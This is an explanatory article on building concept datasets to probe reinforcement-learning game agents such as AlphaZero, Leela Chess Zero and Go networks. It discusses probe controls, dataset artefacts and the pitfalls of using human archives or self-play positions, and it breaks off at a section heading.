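# Concept datasets for probing reinforcement-learning agents: concepts defined by programs and the artefacts of synthetic data

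## What a concept dataset is and when it is representative

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A state is one situation in which the agent may have to act, such as a chess position, or a frame of a video game together with the variables that the screen does not show. In most current work the agent is a neural network. It receives the state as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into another, and the last layers output a choice of action. The numbers that a layer computes for a given state are the layer's activations.

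AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games, is the best-studied case. Its chess network takes in a position as 8 × 8 × 119 numbers, which cover the current board, the seven boards before it and details such as castling rights. The position then passes through 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). These activations have no labels, so looking at them will not show whether the network has formed something like the human idea of a threat, or of a king in check.

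The usual method is probing, in which researchers collect many states, label each one by whether the concept holds in it, and train a small second model, the probe, to predict the label from the agent's activations. These labelled states form a concept dataset. If a simple probe correctly predicts the labels of states it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the concept in an accessible form. But the result depends on the states as well as the network, so a poor choice of states can make the activations appear to contain a concept that is absent, or hide one that is present.

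### From concept to score

The researcher first writes a concept function c(s), a program that takes a state s and returns the concept's value. For example, the chess concept "in check" means that an enemy piece attacks the king of the player to move. Its function finds that king, tests whether any enemy piece attacks its square, and returns 1 if one does and 0 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues let a concept be any function of the network's input, so the value can also be a whole number, such as a difference in pawns, or continuous, such as a chess engine's evaluation.

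Next come the states. The researcher gathers them from some source, runs c on each, and for a yes-or-no concept usually keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives. The trained agent, its weights now frozen, processes every state, and the researcher records the activations z(s) of one layer. Part of the data stays aside for testing. On the rest the researcher fits a logistic probe:

p(s) = σ(w · z(s) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

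Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If p(s) is above 0.5, the probe's answer is "in check". McGrath and colleagues choose w and b to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (p(sᵢ) − c(sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

The first term is the mean squared error over the N training states. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, with its strength set by λ. This penalty drives most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few activations. Training a separate probe for each layer and each saved checkpoint shows where in the network, and when in the agent's training, the concept becomes readable from the activations.

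The score comes from the held-out states. On balanced data a coin toss gets half of them right, so researchers usually report

corrected score = 2 × accuracy − 1

which gives 0 for guessing, 0.8 for 90% accuracy and 1 for perfection. Balance matters here. If one position in twenty were a check, a probe that always answered "no" would reach 95% accuracy and know nothing. For unbalanced data Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses a more general form, (accuracy − m) / (1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. With m at one half it reduces to the formula above.

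The probe is kept simple because it is meant to test whether the network has already computed the concept. Since c(s) is a function of the board, a powerful enough probe could work out checks by itself from the piece positions. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on a language model. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a meaningless task in which every word had a fixed tag picked at random. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the meaningless one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra layer barely helped with parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorising random tags.

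Even a perfect probe score does not show whether the agent uses the information when it picks a move. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) makes this point about material advantage. Its agents represent material advantage, and a human would use it to guess who is winning, but the probe's score does not guarantee that the agents use it the same way.

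### Why a program should do the labelling

A strong player could not label enough positions by hand to train a reliable probe. A probe on one AlphaZero block has 16,384 weights, and a linear probe with far fewer examples than weights can fit almost any set of labels. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) saw this in *Probing the Probes*, where they trained probes on an image-recognition network for 148 object concepts, using just 100 images per concept. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%. The chess studies used far more data. McGrath and colleagues had between 50,363 and 100,000 training positions for each yes-or-no concept, and Hammersborg and Strümke assembled 500,000 positions per concept, a fifth of them for testing.

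Rare concepts require searching even more positions. If a concept holds in one position out of 500 (an invented figure), finding 25,000 positives requires 12.5 million positions, nearly all of which the researcher will discard. A program can search that many. McGrath and colleagues ran their concept functions over every position in 100,000 recorded games, but their data for the rarer concepts was still less balanced than they wanted.

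A program also removes the ambiguity of a verbal definition. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) describe "has_mate_threat" as "Checkmate is available" in their list of concepts, but a caption describes it as whether the opponent could mate the agent in a single move. These two definitions have different positive examples, and only the code shows which one the probe learned. Researchers can also reuse the code on other networks. AlphaZero is not public, but in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) applied concept functions for eight chess concepts to Leela Chess Zero's openly available networks and obtained results close to AlphaZero's.

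A program's exact definition of a concept can still be the wrong one. For many of their concepts, McGrath and colleagues used the evaluation code of the chess engine Stockfish 8. Its "threats" function counts threats and also weighs how serious they are, so a low probe score may mean that AlphaZero does not detect threats or only that it weighs them differently from Stockfish. "In check" avoids this problem because the rules of chess define it completely.

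### Representative of what?

A concept dataset also needs a source of states. Hammersborg and Strümke, who had trained small agents on reduced chess boards, discuss this at the end of their 2022 paper. Ideally, they write, a program defines the concept, so that researchers can extract examples from a large repository of states. This may be hard for complex problems, and it requires an efficient simulator. If the simulator represents a real application, its samples must also resemble the states the agent would encounter in its "true environment". Otherwise, "subtleties of synthetic data" might hinder detection. They add that this was not a problem in their own case, but do not say what the subtleties might be.

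A more precise term for their "true environment" is the target distribution, which is the set of states, with their frequencies, about which the researcher wants to make a claim. For a chess agent, this is usually the positions that come up in its own games; for a warehouse robot, it would be conditions in the real warehouse, including people and bad lighting. A concept dataset is representative if its states resemble the target distribution closely enough for the probe's results to apply to it too.

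A balanced dataset differs in one respect from the positions an agent meets in play, because the agent is in check in fewer than half of them. This does little harm as long as the dataset's check positions resemble the check positions the agent meets, and the rest resemble the agent's other positions. Problems arise when the two groups come from different sources.

Allchin measured how much the source of the states matters in a setting with perfect labels. His agents steer a small hidden machine that changes state with every symbol it receives. An agent picks about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest version, the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The concept function therefore needs the whole sequence of symbols, but it is never wrong. Allchin trained agents on 153 such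 machines and probed them twice, once on states from the agents' own runs and once on states from random play. He counted a machine as a failure if the probes recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over always giving the most common answer. By this measure, 106 machines failed on states from the agents' own runs and 112 on states from random play. The two groups shared 102 machines, so the source changed the result for 14. The effect is small, probably because these machines have at most seven states and the agents' own runs already visited nearly all of them. A chess agent sees only a tiny fraction of the legal positions, so the choice of source can matter far more in chess.

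### Artefacts, false detections and missed detections

An artefact is a feature that correlates with the label because of how the researcher made the dataset, not because of the concept. Suppose a researcher is collecting 1,000 chess positions with a check and 1,000 without. She runs short of positions with a check, so she takes the rest from a book of endgame exercises. As a result, 80% of the positives are late-game positions, compared with 30% of the negatives.

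A probe that detects only the phase of the game and answers "in check" whenever few pieces are left would be right on 800 of the positives and 700 of the negatives. Its accuracy would be 75% and its corrected score 0.5, even though it has no information about checks. In general, the corrected score of such a shortcut is the share of positives with few pieces left minus the share of negatives with few pieces left, here 0.8 − 0.3. If phase and check are unrelated, the two shares are equal and the score is zero.

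Testing on held-out states does not reveal the problem, because the researcher splits one dataset in two. Both halves contain the same 80% and 30%, and the shortcut scores 75% on each. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own work, held-out sets ensure that a confounder carries over to new positions but cannot be used to distinguish it from the concept.

The error in this example is a false detection: the probe scores well although the network does not represent the concept. Artefacts can cause this, and so can correlations in the world. If checks come late in the agent's games, even a perfectly representative dataset will contain that correlation. The researcher can remove it by choosing negatives with the same mix of phases as the positives, but this moves the dataset away from the target distribution. Sometimes the rules of the game make it impossible to remove a correlation.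 McGrath and colleagues describe a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept cannot change without the other.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show how accurate a probe can be using correlated features alone. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe, then collected 50 images that it had wrongly accepted as containing the object. They trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The second probe for "horse", for example, was trained without any images of horses, then tested on the same images as the first. The second probes averaged 74% accuracy against 81% for the ordinary ones, or 0.48 against 0.62 as corrected scores. The design somewhat favours this conclusion, because the first probe selected the second's examples, and what it had learned about real horses could have influenced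 the selection. The experiment also used an image classifier and very small training sets. Still, the results make it hard to treat a probe's accuracy as proof that it detects the concept itself.

The opposite error is a missed detection, in which the probe scores badly although the network represents the concept on the states it normally encounters. Suppose that the researcher scatters pieces at random to produce checks. The agent has never seen boards like these, so its activations on them may follow no familiar pattern, and the probe may fail where it would have succeeded on positions from real games. Hammersborg and Strümke's word "hinder" suggests this error. The probe's design can also cause a low score even when the network represents the concept. The network may encode the concept in a way that no weighted sum can read, or the penalty on the weights may be too strict for a concept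 spread over many squares. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues regard failures with low accuracy as easier to notice, and they are right in the sense that a low score prompts a second look, while a corrected score of 0.8 rarely does.

### Four controls

A control is a comparison probe that shows how much of a score comes from some other source. McGrath and colleagues used the first two controls in the table below. The third comes from *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), a study of the board game Hex. The fourth is older than the work on game-playing agents, and Hewitt and Liang mention it as an established baseline in language research. The last column gives the expected corrected score when each control is applied to the invented chess dataset above.

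| Control | What the comparison probe gets | Expected score on the game-phase example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The board itself, in place of activations | About 0.5 |
| Random labels | The real activations, with labels from a coin toss | About 0 |
| Scrambled states | Activations for boards with their squares shuffled, and the original labels | About 0.5, since shuffling keeps the number of pieces |
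| Untrained network | Activations from the same network with random weights | Up to 0.5, if the piece count survives the random layers |

Random labels detect a probe that memorises, but not the artefact. Hammersborg and Strümke ran this control in 2022 and got roughly 0 in every layer, which suggests that the probe wasn't memorising but doesn't show whether the positions were sound. The other three controls reveal the artefact by scoring about as well as the real probe. However, a high score on raw input can also mean that the concept is easy to read off the board, as McGrath and colleagues found for the count of each side's pieces. All four controls guard only against false detection. When a probe fails and the states may be the cause, the remedy is a second dataset from the agent's own runs.

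## Archives of human games: AlphaZero's chess positions and annotated Go

The ChessBase Mega Database, a commercial archive of chess games, goes back to a game from Valencia in 1475 and holds thousands of games for each decade of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues took their positions from ChessBase when they probed AlphaZero in 2021, in a study they revised in 2022. They chose AlphaZero because it had learned only from the rules and its own games, without seeing a human game. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, such as image classifiers, but those networks had learned from human data, which could explain the resemblance. The dataset used to probe AlphaZero did depend on people, who had played every position in it and written every function that labelled the positions.

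### 209 concept functions

One of the simplest functions tests for the bishop pair. Each player starts with one bishop on the light squares and one on the dark squares, and a bishop never changes colour, so a player who loses one can no longer attack half the board with a bishop. The function is

c(s) = 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 functions themselves, covering forks, pins, checks, open files, attacks on the queen and many features of pawn structure. Most need only the rules of chess and a condition or two. For example, a knight fork is an unpinned knight that attacks two pieces of higher value. The printed list of functions contains at least one error, so it can't replace the code. It defines "has_double_pawn" as true if a file contains one or more pawns of a given colour, which would be true for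 any player with a pawn left. Doubled pawns are two pawns of the same colour on one file, and the code presumably tests for that.

One group of labels, "capture_happens_next_move", does not fit the paper's definition of a concept as a function of the network's input. Such a label is true if the next move in the game record captured a piece on a given square. Two players can reach the same position and only one of them may capture, so the board alone does not determine the label. The label also depends on the archive, because it records a human's choice and AlphaZero might have chosen differently.

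The other 93 functions come from Stockfish 8. A chess engine searches through sequences of moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. Stockfish 8's function has separate hand-written parts for material, pawns, mobility, king safety, threats, space and so on. Many parts return a score for White, a score for Black and the difference between them, and each of these comes in a middlegame version, an endgame version and a blend of the two that depends on how far the game has gone. The researchers mostly used the differences:

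threats_total(s) = threats_White(s) − threats_Black(s)

They picked version 8 on purpose, because earlier writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's.

### From games to training data

McGrath and colleagues drew their 100,000 games at random from the archive, labelled every position and then removed duplicates. Many games share their first moves, so without this last step the same opening positions would appear in both the training and the test data. Each continuous concept had 100,000 positions for training, another 30,000 for choosing the strength of the penalty and another 30,000 for the final test. For the rarest yes-or-no concepts, balancing cut the training data by about half.

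Whole games also supply the seven earlier boards that AlphaZero takes as input along with the current one. A position composed by a researcher has no earlier boards to supply. Leela Chess Zero, the open network modelled on AlphaZero, presents the same problem. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids it by using a version of Leela fine-tuned to take only the current board as input, which makes altered positions easier to produce.

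Removing duplicates does not make the test data fully independent. The researchers sampled individual positions rather than whole games, so two positions one move apart can end up in the training and test sets. This hardly matters for a common concept. If a game lasts about 80 positions, 100,000 games yield some 8 million, and a sample of 160,000 takes about two from each game. For a rare concept, the sample has to include a much larger share of the available positives. A pawn that waits on the seventh rank for ten moves could supply ten nearly identical positives, some for training and some for testing. McGrath and colleagues knew that neighbouring positions are similar, and limited AlphaZero's own training to an average of 30 positions per game for that reason. Splitting the archive by game would have kept similar positions from the same game out of opposite sets.

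### Sparse probes and two controls

For yes-or-no concepts the researchers used the penalised logistic probe described earlier. For continuous ones they fitted a plain weighted sum of the activations, with the same kind of penalty, and scored it by

r² = 1 − Σ (c(sᵢ) − ĉ(sᵢ))² / Σ (c(sᵢ) − c̄)²

where ĉ(sᵢ) is the probe's prediction for test position sᵢ and c̄ is the average label. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

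McGrath and colleagues used two controls, one that probed the raw board instead of the activations and one that replaced the concept labels with random numbers from a normal distribution. AlphaZero's activations are a function of its input, so no layer can contain information that the input lacks. A probe can still do better on a layer than on the raw board, because the layer can put the information into a form that a weak probe can use. McGrath and colleagues compare the difference to that between an image and its encrypted copy, which has the same content but is of little use to a viewer.

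Their result for material shows that beating this control does not always mean the network has computed something difficult. The difference in material is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. An unrestricted linear probe could therefore compute it directly from the input, but it would need 640 weights, one for each of five piece types on each of 64 squares for both players. The penalty discourages using so many. As a result, the material difference became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode it compactly. The gap between probing the activations and probing the raw board thus reflects how few numbers encode a quantity as well as whether the network had to compute it.

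### What the probes found

AlphaZero trained for a million steps. Probes predicted Stockfish's total score poorly from the early checkpoints, but their accuracy improved after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, they reached an r² above 0.75 after ten network blocks. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise around 32,000 steps, roughly when AlphaZero began playing recognisable openings. A second training run gave similar results.

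These curves are stronger evidence than any single score because the positions, labels and probe-fitting method stayed the same at every checkpoint, so a rise has to come from a change in the network. The earliest checkpoints serve as an untrained-network control, although training might also make a confounding feature easier to read.

Probing accuracy peaked in different parts of the network for different concepts. Accuracy for "has_mate_threat", which is true if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, rose throughout the network. The bishop pair is clearest in the middle to late layers, and only late in training, according to the review of earlier work in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). Accuracy for threats and material imbalance peaked early in the network and then dropped sharply, so probing only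 the last layer would have underestimated both.

Some concepts never became predictable, and a disproportionate number of them involve pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on the same colour squares as that player's only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty on the probe's weights, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a pawn concept may therefore need more weights. If so, the network represents these concepts but the probe fails to detect them.

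The penalty can also make a probe's weights depend on the archive of games used to train it. The authors imagine a set of 64 activations, one per square, each of which is active when a queen on that square can be captured. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured in the training games. It would then miss possible captures on other squares, even though the network represents them.

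### Where Stockfish and the network disagree

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the final network, taking the test positions in the top 0.05% for squared error, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

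This happens because the two systems search differently. Suppose a black queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts White as a queen down. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search continues through the exchange and applies the function after the captures end. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network accounts for the coming recapture. A probe on that network will therefore give White a higher score than the Stockfish label.

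Twelve positions is a small sample, and the authors do not report how often a queen can be taken in the rest of the test set. But players seldom leave a queen where it can be captured except during an exchange, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The authors also say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cut-off.

All 12 labels were correct in the sense that each was exactly what Stockfish's function returns, but the function was never meant to judge positions halfway through an exchange on its own. McGrath and colleagues included such positions because they labelled every position of every game. A dataset meant to test whether the network evaluates positions as Stockfish does could leave them out, or use the score after a short search as its label. The second option would change the concept, since the label would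 then include some look-ahead.

More generally, anyone with the same version of an engine can reproduce the number its function gives a position, but that number does not define "king safety" as players understand it. Stockfish's king safety score combines the number and type of attacking pieces, the shelter around the king, a penalty for standing where there are no pawns, and other terms. As with threats, a network could represent all of these and weigh them differently. McGrath and colleagues call their choice of engine arbitrary, and point out that other engines, other versions of Stockfish and any given grandmaster would judge differently.

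Narrower concepts help explain why a probe scores poorly. The probes did rather poorly on Stockfish's score for threats, but well on "the opponent can capture the queen" and "the opponent threatens mate". If AlphaZero did not represent threats at all, the probes should have failed on these two concepts as well. The low score therefore probably reflects how Stockfish adds threats up, or the penalty on the probe.

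### Human positions for an agent that never saw any

McGrath and colleagues used a fixed archive of human games so that they could compare checkpoints on the same positions. AlphaZero plays randomly at the start of training and at a superhuman level late in training. If they had probed each checkpoint on its own games, a change in the score could have come from the positions rather than the network.

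But human games are not the target distribution, and the paper's data on openings illustrate the difference. The variety of first moves, measured in bits, would be log₂ 20 = 4.32 if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. Top-level human play at the end of the twentieth century comes to 1.87 bits, about as varied as an even choice among four moves. After a million training steps, three AlphaZero networks gave 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight. Part of that variety comes from noise that the training procedure deliberately adds, but the noise also shapes the games AlphaZero learns from.

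The target distribution of positions AlphaZero meets also varies between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies at move three. Of four AlphaZero networks trained from different random starts, two gave the Berlin defence, a knight move, a probability of about 90%, while the other two preferred a pawn move and gave the Berlin under 8%.

The mismatch is probably worst for the early checkpoints. A network trained only on clumsy games may produce unfamiliar activations on a grandmaster's position, so some of the low early scores could reflect probes failing to detect concepts that the network does represent. McGrath and colleagues do not report repeating the probes on self-play positions, so the size of this effect is unknown. The high scores are less affected. If a probe can detect a concept on positions unlike those the agent trained on, poor coverage is no reason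 to doubt that the activations contain that information.

One experiment in the paper shows the effect of correlations in human play. It measured how each activation varies with the pieces on each square, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Each activation in AlphaZero's first layer receives piece positions from only a three-by-three block of squares. One activation centred on e4 responded to a particular row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. It also correlated with rooks on a1 and a8, which are outside its block, because that row occurs mostly in certain openings, before those rooks have moved. A probe trained to detect a rook on a1 could therefore use this activation to do better than chance, even though the activation receives no input from that square.

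In principle, an experimenter can separate a concept from others that occur with it by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. McGrath and colleagues admit that their probes cannot do this by themselves, and the rules of chess can prevent it, as in the earlier example of the queen that shields its own king.

The paper also discusses editing the activations that the probe reads and observing the effect on later layers. This would test whether the network uses those activations, but the edited values may be unlike any that a real position produces, in which case the later layers may give meaningless results. Other researchers have since used Stockfish's architecture to train comparison networks without the concept.

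### Go: labels from what reviewers wrote

Some concepts are hard to define with a program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. A program can easily find an atari, a threat to capture stones on the next move, but nobody has a good rule for "influence" or for "sente", which roughly means having the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore took labels from the words human reviewers used.

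The annotated Go games came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Players submitted games, and stronger players commented on them move by move. The researchers collected 10,000 games, of which 9,524 used the full-sized board, with 458,182 comments in total. The median comment was 14 words long. They searched the comments for Go terms from an online glossary and kept the 30 most frequent. For each term, they labelled a position 1 if its comment used the term and 0 if not. They added 60 ordinary words, such as "the", "feel" and "hope", as controls.

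Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules for four concepts: cuts, eyes, walls and ladders. A wall, for instance, is four or more stones of one colour in a connected row or column. An archive can lack examples of the concept a researcher is looking for, as the case of ladders shows. A ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board, but experienced players can see who will win it and rarely play it out. Tomlin and colleagues could not count on finding finished ladders in the games, so they labelled moves that would start or continue one.

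The annotated Go study probed two networks, one trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning like AlphaGo Zero. Since most words are missing from most comments, the study scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network | Rough meaning |
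|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 | attack on a stone approaching a corner |
| joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 | standard local exchange |
| fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 | first phase of the game |
| ko | 0.80 | 0.86 | repeated capture |
| atari | 0.69 | 0.73 | stones one move from capture |
| eye | 0.67 | 0.73 | empty points that one colour encloses |
| me | 0.60 | 0.62 | another word for eye |
| up | 0.56 | 0.58 | towards the centre |
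| opponents (control) | 0.85 | 0.89 | none specific to Go |

The 30 Go terms averaged 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for the other network, while the four rules averaged 0.96 and 0.98. Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of this gap to noise in the comments. The table contains some obvious cases, such as "me", which is a Japanese term for an eye and also one of the most common words in English. Reviewers also discuss things that never happened in the game and leave out what both players can already see.

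An invented example shows how much damage this does. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 positions contain an atari. Reviewers mention it in 20 of those, and use the word in 16 of the other 800 while discussing what might have happened. Of the 36 comments with the word, 20 (56%) belong to positions with an atari. Of the 964 without it, 180 (19%) do. For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUC is

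(1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.56 − 0.19) / 2 ≈ 0.68

A perfect atari detector would score an AUC of 0.68 on these labels, so we can infer very little about how well the network represents a concept from an AUC of about 0.7 for its word.

High scores are also hard to interpret. The three most predictable terms in the table, pincer, joseki and fuseki, all relate to the opening, when the board is still nearly empty, so a probe that only estimated the number of stones would partly predict each of them. The control word "opponents" raises further doubts. For the reinforcement-learning network, it was more predictable than any Go term except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the word correlates with certain Go concepts. That is plausible, but the Go terms could also be predictable because they correlate with other concepts.

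As a group, the Go terms were still clearly more predictable than the control words, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. The probes also detected the terms most easily in later layers, while the rule-based concepts were detectable in early ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the comments describe more abstract patterns. It might also be because reviewers choose what to write about based on which moves matter, and a network that outputs moves computes that in its later layers. Either way, the words label what a strong player found worth mentioning, so they can't be used as labels for what was on the board.

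### Datasets in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent chess studies mostly take their positions from Lichess, a free online server whose public archive holds more than 7.4 billion rated games. Programs usually generate the labels, as in 2021, but the studies now probe different networks, several of which were not trained by reinforcement learning.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, probed Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human of a given rating would make. Maia-2 was trained on Lichess games, so the human archive is close to its target distribution, which was not the case for AlphaZero. Of their 172 yes-or-no concepts, 40 follow McGrath and colleagues. They left out anything that requires a search, such as Stockfish's evaluation after looking ahead. Each concept had up to 5,000 positive examples and as many negative ones. Average accuracy was 96%, or 0.92 as a corrected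 score, and it barely changed when the researchers set the network to play like a beginner instead of an expert. They conclude that the network plays worse at the beginner setting because it uses the same knowledge differently.

The definitions of most of these concepts could produce an artefact. For each of the 64 squares, one concept is true if an enemy piece stands there and has more attackers than defenders, and another is the equivalent for the player's own pieces. Every positive for e5 therefore has an enemy piece on e5. If only 20% of the negatives do, a probe that predicts a positive whenever there is an enemy piece on e5 would be right on all the positives and 80% of the negatives. With balanced classes, its accuracy would be 90%, even though it ignored attackers and defenders. It would do even better on a corner square, where enemy pieces are rarer. Jiao and colleagues describe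 balancing the two classes but not matching them on whether the square holds such a piece. Steady accuracy across skill levels could then partly mean that the network represents where the pieces are at every skill level. Negatives with a well-defended enemy piece on the same square would show whether the probe detects more than the piece's presence.

Another experiment supports their main conclusion. They retrained only the network's last layer, using positions where the network had blundered at low ratings but found the best move at high ones. On new positions of this kind, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the activations already contained the information needed to find the better moves.

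Some researchers still use expert labels. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, took positions from a collection of 1,500 that experts had sorted by strategic theme, such as knight outposts or control of the centre. They trained probes on a large transformer that plays without search, then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in random order. Accuracy fell for all six themes. For knight outposts, the accuracy of logistic probes fell from 79.6% to 67.9%.

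Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and they put the drop at 10–20%. The drops in their table are smaller on the whole, averaging about 7.6 percentage points across three kinds of probe and six themes, with a range of 1.5 to 11.7. They could also have other causes. The network plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, so these positions lie outside its target distribution, and the two sets of labels come from separate rounds of expert annotation. Logistic probes trained only on Chess960 positions did worse on every theme than those trained on ordinary chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that such positions are inherently harder for the network, but a shortage of training data could be enough to explain the result, since five-fold cross-validation on 240 positions left each probe with at most 192 examples for 1,024 activations.

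Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play, is the closest current counterpart to AlphaZero. Much of the recent work on it uses puzzles, which are positions with a single clearly winning line. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 in which a middle layer favours the right move but the final output does not. Their probes predict the third move of the winning line, so the label comes from the puzzle's solution. These positions are atypical, and 87.3% of the second group involve a sacrifice. A few thousand clear cases are enough to show that Leela can represent future moves, but relying on such unusual positions would seriously weaken any claim about how often these representations matter in its ordinary games.

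Other researchers start from the network and look for the concept afterwards. *Chessformer* (2026) breaks a network's activations down into thousands of features and interprets each one from the positions that activate it most strongly. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the researchers also check their interpretation of a feature by writing a rule for what they think it detects and measuring how often the rule and the feature agree. This rule is a concept function, written at the end of the process instead of the beginning. The positions still matter, because a feature that responds to two things will seem to respond to only one if the other never occurs in the archive.

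More recent work also uses commentary, with language models turning it into code. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests an earlier system that generates chess commentary from 21 concept probes on Leela. The language model Fable 5 translates each comment into up to three yes-or-no Python functions, and two further calls to the model check that the functions preserve the comment's meaning. A comment that yields no working function scores zero. On generalisation to new positions, the probe-based commentary scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a simple baseline and 0.296 for the paper's own method. A function can be run on any board, including those where the reviewer did not mention the concept, whereas Tomlin and colleagues could only count words.

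## Positions made by self-play: chess on small boards

Few environments have an archive of human play, but if an agent learned by self-play, self-play can also produce the states for a concept dataset. Hammersborg and Strümke did this in 2022 for two reduced forms of chess that have no database of recorded games, Silverman chess on a 4 × 5 board and Los Alamos chess on a 6 × 6 board.

They used small boards to reduce the computation needed for training. They cite an estimate that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to reach its peak strength, far more than most research groups can run. Their 4 × 5 agent trained on 25,000 games and their 6 × 6 agent on 200,000.

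Both agents learn much as AlphaZero does. A Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along the most promising continuations, uses the network's outputs to choose each move. The network then trains on the finished games, and the updated version plays the next batch. Hammersborg and Strümke built the full tree of the 4 × 5 game and found that perfect play ends in a draw. By the end of training, their agent drew almost all its games against itself, which they take as a sign that it had found an ideal style of play. This is fairly weak evidence, because two players that make the same mistakes can also draw. Comparing the agent's moves with the tree would show whether it plays perfectly.

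### Half a million positions per concept

To make a concept dataset, Hammersborg and Strümke had the saved checkpoints of an agent play each other, with some noise added to their choice of moves. They took a random 10% of the positions from these games, labelled them with the concept function, and repeated the process until they had 250,000 positives and 250,000 negatives.

They used many checkpoints to avoid favouring the networks they were testing. Positions taken only from the final agent's games might have lowered the early checkpoints' scores, as grandmaster games may have done for AlphaZero.

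Without the noise, two fixed networks that always play their preferred move would repeat the same game. Forty checkpoints, for example, could produce only 40 × 40 = 1,600 different games, even if each also played itself. At 40 positions per game, that is 64,000 positions, and a 10% sample would leave 6,400. Noise makes the supply almost unlimited, but it also changes the positions, since a random move is often a blunder. Blunders are useful for finding rare positives, such as a queen left open to capture, but they lead to positions that the trained agent would seldom reach by itself.

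Sampling 10% of the positions reduces the number of near-copies from the same game but requires ten times as many games. If a concept holds in 1% of positions, collecting 250,000 positives requires 25 million sampled positions, and so 250 million positions in all. At 40 positions per game, that is more than six million games, about 30 times as many as the 6 × 6 agent trained on.

On a board with only 20 squares, different games are likely to reach the same position, and sampling does not remove these copies. Hammersborg and Strümke do not mention removing duplicates, so some positions may be in both the training and the test data. Their random-label control might not reveal this overlap, because if each copy gets its own random label, the training copy's label does not help the probe predict the test copy's label. A better control would give all copies of a position the same random label.

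Mixing checkpoints can also create an artefact. Suppose half of the sampled positions come from weak checkpoints and half from strong ones, and the opponent's queen can be captured in 10% of the weak positions and 2% of the strong ones. After balancing, 83% of the positives and 48% of the negatives come from weak play. A probe that detects only signs of weak play would get a corrected score of 0.83 − 0.48 = 0.35. Taking equal numbers of positives and negatives from each pair of checkpoints would prevent this, but Hammersborg and Strümke describe balancing only the dataset as a whole.

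### A fast and exact simulator

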